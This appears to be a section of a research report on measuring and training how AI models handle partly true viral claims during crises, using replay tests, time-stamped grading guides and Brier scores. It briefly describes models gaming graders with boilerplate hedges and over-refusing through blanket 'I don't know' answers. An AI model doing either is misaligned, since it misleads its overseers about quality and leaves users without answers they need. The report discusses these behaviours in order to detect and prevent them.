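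Each case would contain a viral post, a time, and the web pages available at that time. Archived copies are necessary because publishers update their pages. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) shows how archives can help: its researchers compared current pages, sentence by sentence, with the last version saved before a set date to find out what had changed. The same post would appear at several different hours. For the claim that the Boston police had named Tripathi as a bomber, the grading guide might look like this:

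| Time of question | True kernel | Correction | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a.m. on 19 April 2013 | Tripathi is missing, and the FBI has released pictures of two suspects | No police statement names him | Who the suspects are |
| 8 a.m. the same day | He is missing, and the police are looking for a bomber | The FBI has named other people as the suspects | Where he is |
| A month later | He was missing at the time of the attack | He had no part in it and had died weeks earlier | Nothing that affects the answer |

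At 4 a.m., "He is innocent" would have been correct, but the available evidence did not establish it. The guide should give no credit for that verdict, because rewarding it would teach the model to guess. In the last case, an answer that still called his involvement "unconfirmed" should lose points.

Kalai and colleagues' scoring scheme could be applied to each part of a claim. For the plant post at 6 p.m., suppose the grader gives 1 point for correctly stating the status of each of the four claims, 0 for not addressing it, and −3 for getting it wrong. For the water claim, the correct status is "nobody knows yet." The part-by-part answer would earn 4 points and the blanket hedge 0. The flat denial would score −8 at best, because it wrongly rejects the explosion, the smoke and the water claim. If the grader instead scored a single verdict on the whole post, the flat denial could get full marks.

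The model must not already know how the events used in training turned out. A current model will know about the Boston bombing, so a developer would have to use newer events or change the names and details. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past its stated cutoff and recommends treating its release date as the limit of its knowledge. For the misinformation playbook, researchers also asked their model what it knew about 20 events and excluded 12 that it could already describe.

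A training set built from fact-checkers' archives would contain few true claims and could teach the model that viral posts are nearly always false. The rumours that Zubiaga and colleagues followed are a better guide to the right mix of cases, since many of them proved true or were never resolved. The training set should also include real events that sounded absurd when they happened.

### Side effects

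Rewards for caution can make a model cautious about everything. R-Tuning, an older method, trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it can't answer. When Wei and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-7B without retrieval, average errors fell from 61.4% to 11.3%, but so did correct answers, from 22.7% to 9.8%. TruthRL produced almost as few errors (12.9%) and nearly twice as many correct answers (18.6%).

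Some models hedge heavily even without this training. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 chose "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half of the claims it had to judge from memory. This may be reasonable without search, but an assistant that did the same after finding the fire service's statement would be useless. Cases with plenty of evidence should therefore make up a large part of the training, and the grader should penalise unnecessary doubt.

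A model can also learn to satisfy the grader without helping the user. If the guide rewards any mention of an unknown, the model may add "some details remain unconfirmed" to every answer. The grader should give credit only for naming a specific unknown, such as the missing water test. Developers often use another language model as the grader, and Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes mark confident wrong answers as correct. People should therefore check a sample of the highest-scoring answers, where these problems are most likely to appear.

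### Cheaper changes to prompts and search

A developer can change a prompt or search setting much faster than it can retrain a model, and such a change is enough to fix some problems. Web search, for example, resolved Gemini's disagreement with Karpathy about what year it was. An app could also attach the date to every question and automatically search when a user pastes in a post about an attack or accident. Pathirage and Srijomkwan did not test adding time cues, but their results suggest that doing so would help.

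Prompting improves calibration less than training with a calibration reward does. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence, the gap between its confidence and accuracy fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had a gap of 0.09 even without that reasoning.

Search doesn't reliably reduce excessive doubt either. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 33% of the true premises about cancer without documents and 31% with web search. If an assistant denies recent events, its developer should first try changing the search settings. If it searches but still treats every unproven claim as false, it probably needs training on cases where the right answer is that nobody knows yet.

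## Measuring the behaviour

A developer who changes a prompt, a search setting or a model's training needs to know whether the answers got better. The audits and benchmarks described so far each test part of the behaviour, but none follows one claim through the first days of a crisis and checks at each stage whether the answer fits the evidence.

### Replaying a crisis

A replay test would do this with cases like those proposed for training. The tester stores the web pages, posts and search results that existed 1, 6, 24 and 72 hours after an event, and asks the same question each time in a new conversation, with only the material from that hour. Graders then judge each answer by what the stored material supported, whatever came out later. For the chemical plant, the test might look like this:

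| Hour | New evidence | What a good answer should say |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fire service confirms the explosion, and residents post videos of dark smoke | The explosion is real, and nobody has measured the smoke or tested the water |
| 6 | Still no measurements and no notice about the water | The same, with the time of the search and advice to use bottled water |
| 24 | A laboratory finds harmful chemicals in the smoke | The toxic release is real, and the water is still untested |
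| 72 | Water tests come back clean, and records show that officials had no earlier results | The water is safe, the claim of a cover-up is false, and the resident can stop buying bottled water |

Every label in the test needs a time, because the sentence "nobody has tested the water" is correct at hour 24 and wrong at hour 72. *CAAFC* (2026) examined claims in AVeriTeC and another dataset where the stored evidence and a fresh Google search reflected different dates. In every case, at least two of three AI models chose the fresh evidence.

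Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing test in *LiveFact*. They had a language model write 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025, then checked the claims themselves. Models judge each claim real, fake or ambiguous at three stages, using material published up to three days before the headline, up to the day of the headline, or up to three days after it. The correct label is "ambiguous" for 3,698 claims at the first stage but only 1,489 at the last.

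Xu and colleagues score each verdict twice, against the eventual truth and against what the evidence supported at the time. At the first stage, GPT-5.2 matched the eventual truth 48% of the time and the evidence 81% of the time, because it usually answered "ambiguous" when the evidence was inconclusive. Llama 3.3 70B matched them 45% and 24% of the time, because it kept giving firm verdicts without evidence. However, always answering "ambiguous" would have matched the evidence 84% of the time, more often than any of the 18 models in the main comparison. The researchers therefore also report an F1 score that gives the three labels equal weight.

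*LiveFact* can't show how a model behaves at hour 1 or hour 6. Its first stage ends before the event makes the news, and its second covers the whole day, because many web pages give a date but no time. Each claim also has a single label, so a model gets no credit for confirming that an explosion happened while doubting what the same claim says about the water.

### Keeping later facts out

The easiest way to build a replay is to search today's web with a date filter, but this lets later facts in. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the filters on about 390 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff. Such pages made a model look far better than it was, improving its Brier score from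 0.24 to 0.11. On this measure of error, 0 is perfect and a constant guess of 50% earns 0.25.

Some publishers had updated old pages, and some pages carried the wrong date. A 2016 article had a sidebar about a missile launch in December 2023. Even an omission can reveal the answer. A timeline of US–Iranian conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war showed that there had been none by 2024. In the plant case, a later timeline with no mention of contaminated water would let the assistant infer that the water was clean.

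The order of search results can also reveal what happened later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a search for "Yamal" limited to the first half of 2022. One of the top five results was a discussion of Lamine Yamal, then a 14-year-old footballer known only to visitors of a Barcelona fans' forum.

Testers can avoid these problems by saving search results as events unfold. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) did this in *ForecastGym* for 150 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Every two days from 14 September 2026, they saved the results from four search services. After the events, they repeated some of the searches on three of the services, using date filters. Depending on the service, the results effectively stated the outcome for 43% to 92% of the 60 questions they sampled.

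Their recordings also show why a replay should include more than one search service. Four in five web addresses appeared in only one of the four services' results. Switching service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the best and worst of four models differed by only 0.027. To replay a crisis, the tester would have to save search results every hour at first, before anyone knows which rumours will matter.

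For older crises that nobody recorded at the time, an archive can supply some of the missing material. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) set a cutoff date and combined about 20 million earlier news pages from the public archive Common Crawl with the last Wikipedia revisions before that date. They ranked pages using the archive alone, so a page's later fame could not raise its rank. They also added pages from the live web, but first an AI reviewer that saw neither the question nor the answer judged whether the text was already public by the cutoff date. The reviewer withheld 16% of the pages.

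*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) used a similar archive to replay January to March 2026 one day at a time, with the live web blocked. A crisis replay needs to move hour by hour, and a news archive leaves out most of the social media posts that dominate the first hours. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of websites, has gaps and limits how fast a program can request pages. Graders should therefore work from the stored pages, so that a model doesn't lose points for missing a statement the archive never captured.

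Testers should also try to make their own archive return material from after its cutoff date. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, reports that its search service returned none of the 1,100 items it was checked for that were created after its cutoffs. A separate check of 600 search sessions still found later or undatable content in four.

### Models that already know the ending

A perfect archive is no use if the model learned the outcome in training. A prompt in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tries to solve this by telling the model that "you must assume you never learned it". *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on nine models. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed just 48% of the performance gap between questions whose outcomes they could have learned and questions about later events. The models' written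 reasoning seldom mentioned anything after the cutoff, so reading it would not have revealed the problem.

Asking the model what it knows is no more reliable. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on dated economic facts such as monthly inflation. GPT-5 got 76% right, against about 27% for guessing, but claimed to know only 38%. When they told it to answer as of a past date, its claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed.

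As with training cases, the safest crisis to use is one that happened after the model's release. A tester can check for leaks by turning search off and asking for details that are hard to guess, such as the final death toll. Another check, used by Xu and colleagues, is to replace names such as "Trump" with invented ones such as "Wannetta" in both the claim and the evidence, and count how often the verdict changes. A model that reasons from the evidence should mostly give the same verdict, though renaming does remove some legitimate knowledge, such as which chemicals a real company handles.

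The replay must also state the simulated time, which some models may ignore. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) tested six models on Japanese claims and found that only some responded to a stated reference time.

### Why live tests are needed as well

A replay supplies the search results, so it can't show whether a consumer app would have searched, how soon its search engine finds a new page, or whether it can open a picture. Testing these requires questioning the real apps during a crisis. Suzgun and colleagues put same-day news questions to six chatbots in parallel, and Full Fact repeated its questions daily. A crisis team could combine these methods by asking each app about the same viral posts at hours 1, 6, 24 and 72, repeating the questions several times at each hour, and saving every answer with the pages it cites.

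The main advantage of a live test is that the outcome can't leak, because it hasn't happened yet. But each test happens only once, so a model released the following month can't take it. A model tested during an easy crisis will also look better than one tested during a hard one. If the team saves the search results, as Tao and colleagues did, it can replay the test for later models.

### Scoring the chemical plant answers

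To score an answer, the tester needs a probability for each part of the claim. The tester can ask the model for these after it answers, or ask readers how likely each part seems after reading the answer. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each part's probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the part proves true and 0 if it proves false. In the replay above, the outcome is 1 for the explosion and the toxic release, and 0 for the other two parts.

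| Answer at hour 6 | Explosion | Toxic cloud | Unsafe water | Cover-up | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat denial | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.41 |
| Blanket hedge | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Part-by-part answer | 98% | 60% | 3% | 5% | 0.04 |

The flat denial scores (0.9² + 0.9² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ÷ 4 = 0.41. A flat confirmation that gave every part 90% would score the same. The hedge scores better, at 0.25, but gives the resident no information, so 0.25 is a very low standard.

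Nearly all of the part-by-part answer's error comes from the smoke. A reckless answer that put the toxic cloud at 98%, with no measurement to support it, would have scored better, at 0.001, so a lucky guess can beat a careful estimate in a single crisis. Had the smoke proved harmless, the reckless answer would have scored 0.24 and the part-by-part answer 0.09. If 60% was the right estimate at hour 6, the part-by-part answer would average about 0.06 over many such crises and the reckless one about 0.10.

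To reduce this unfairness, the tester can also score answers against the probabilities that a panel of experts assigns using only the hour 6 material. If the panel gave the toxic cloud a 60% probability, the reckless answer would lose points whatever the smoke turned out to contain.

The score also penalises a mistake about the water no more than one about the cover-up, though only the first could make somebody ill. It ignores wording, so "I can find no evidence that the water is unsafe" and "It is possible that the water is unsafe" would score the same if both came with a probability of 3%. Suggesting bottled water doesn't improve the score.

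Scoring an answer part by part can also miss omitted context. An answer that only confirms the post about forty people going to hospital gets an almost perfect score unless the tester scores the post's implied claim as a separate part.

### Further measures

The rest of the behaviour needs separate measures:

| Measure | What the tester counts | Example from the chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement of the true kernel | Answers that plainly confirm the accurate part | "The fire service has confirmed the explosion" |
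| Correction of the misleading impression | Answers that address the unsupported conclusion a reader would draw from the post | "I can find no evidence that the tap water is unsafe" |
| Dated evidence | Answers that give a source and a time for facts that may change | "As of 6 p.m., the water company has published no results" |
| Revision when facts change | Changed facts that the next answer reflects, and unchanged facts that it leaves alone | Dropping the advice about bottled water at hour 72 |
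| Consistency across wordings | Rephrased questions that get the same assessment of each part | "Is the water safe?" and "Why are they hiding the contamination?" |
| False alarms | Wholly true posts that the assistant calls false, misleading or doubtful | Casting doubt on a post that says only that the plant exploded |

An assistant that called every post "only partly true" could score well on the first two measures, so the test needs many wholly true posts. Such posts are also common in real use, as Wack and Warren found on X.

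For dated evidence, the grader should check that the assistant gave a time and used the newest reliable source. Wang, Wang and Deng examined how AI agents researched their forecasts and found that one recurring error was favouring unofficial reports over newer official statements.

Revision needs testing within a single conversation too, because the resident may return to the same chat the next day. Tao and colleagues compared Gemini 3.8 Flash with and without notes on its earlier forecasts. Without notes, its estimates moved by an average of 8.4 percentage points between stages, and in the same direction as the betting market only half the time. With notes, they moved by an average of 4.5 points and matched the market's direction somewhat more often.

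But notes can also preserve a mistake. Before Norway's central bank raised interest rates in September, all four models drifted toward the wrong answer because they had repeatedly stressed softer inflation in their notes. Goel and colleagues also saw models treat their own earlier notes as fact. An assistant that told the resident at hour 6 that the smoke was harmless might therefore repeat this at hour 24, even when given the laboratory's report.

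Averaging all these measures into one number would let good style make up for a dangerous error. It would be better to report them separately and to set strict limits on the worst mistakes, such as telling the resident at hour 6 that the water is safe.

### Whether graders agree

Most of these measures depend on how someone reads the answer. Wack and Warren had two coders sort 100 of Grok's replies into true, false, mixed and declined. The coders agreed on 99% of the 72 replies that both coded true or false, but on only 84% of the full 100. These figures imply that they agreed on only 13 of the other 28 replies, where at least one coder chose mixed or declined.

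Claude Haiku 4.5, the AI coder, had even more trouble with such replies. Among replies that either Claude or the human coder labelled "mixed" or "declined", Claude agreed with one human coder on 8 of 32 and with the other on 11 of 34. Good answers about partly true claims will mostly fall into this group, so a headline agreement rate of 99% is weak evidence of how reliably anyone can grade them.

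Part of the difficulty is that Claude's instructions put "mixed, partial, or non-committal" replies under one code, so a part-by-part answer and a blanket hedge could be coded the same way. This did little harm in a study of how often Grok confirms posts, but a test of partly true claims has to separate the two. Graders would probably agree more if they answered narrower questions, such as "Does the reply confirm the explosion?" and "Does it call the water safe, unsafe or untested?"

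Narrow questions also make it harder to overlook a bad sentence in a good answer. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examined summaries that people had labelled faithful to their source, although five AI judges had all flagged at least one sentence as unfaithful. A closer review suggested that the AI judges were right more often than the original labels implied.

AI graders are cheap enough to mark thousands of answers, and on some tasks their ratings match people's fairly well. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), an AI judge rated replies to health misinformation. Its overall quality ratings exactly matched the average of three PhD students' ratings 73% of the time and came within half a point 87% of the time. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), five people who judged 30 replies agreed only moderately with each other, but the AI judges' majority verdict matched the human majority 86% of the time.

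AI graders can apply a different standard from people in borderline cases. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. Before using an AI grader, a developer should test it on answers that people have already marked, including plenty of mixed ones.

Expert panels are better placed to decide what the evidence supported at each hour. For the plant, a panel might include a toxicologist, a water engineer and a fact-checker. The panel should see only the stored pages and write the grading guide before reading any answers. Ideally it would do this during the crisis, because it's hard to judge the evidence available at hour 6 fairly after learning the outcome.

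The test should keep claims on which experts disagree. Xu and colleagues replaced claims if their reviewers still disagreed after three rounds. Most of these were in the "ambiguous" category, so this probably removed some of the hardest items. If the panel's estimates for the toxic cloud range from 40% to 70%, the guide can accept any answer within that range.

Neither a panel nor an AI grader can establish what an ordinary person concludes from an answer. Wack and Warren did not observe whether users believed Grok's replies, and few tests of assistants measure this. A tester could show one group the plant post alone and each of the other groups the post with a different answer, then ask everyone how likely each part of the post is to be true and what they would drink. The tester can use their estimates directly to calculate the Brier score. An invented or renamed crisis would keep participants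 from already knowing the outcome. Some participants should see only the answer's first sentence.
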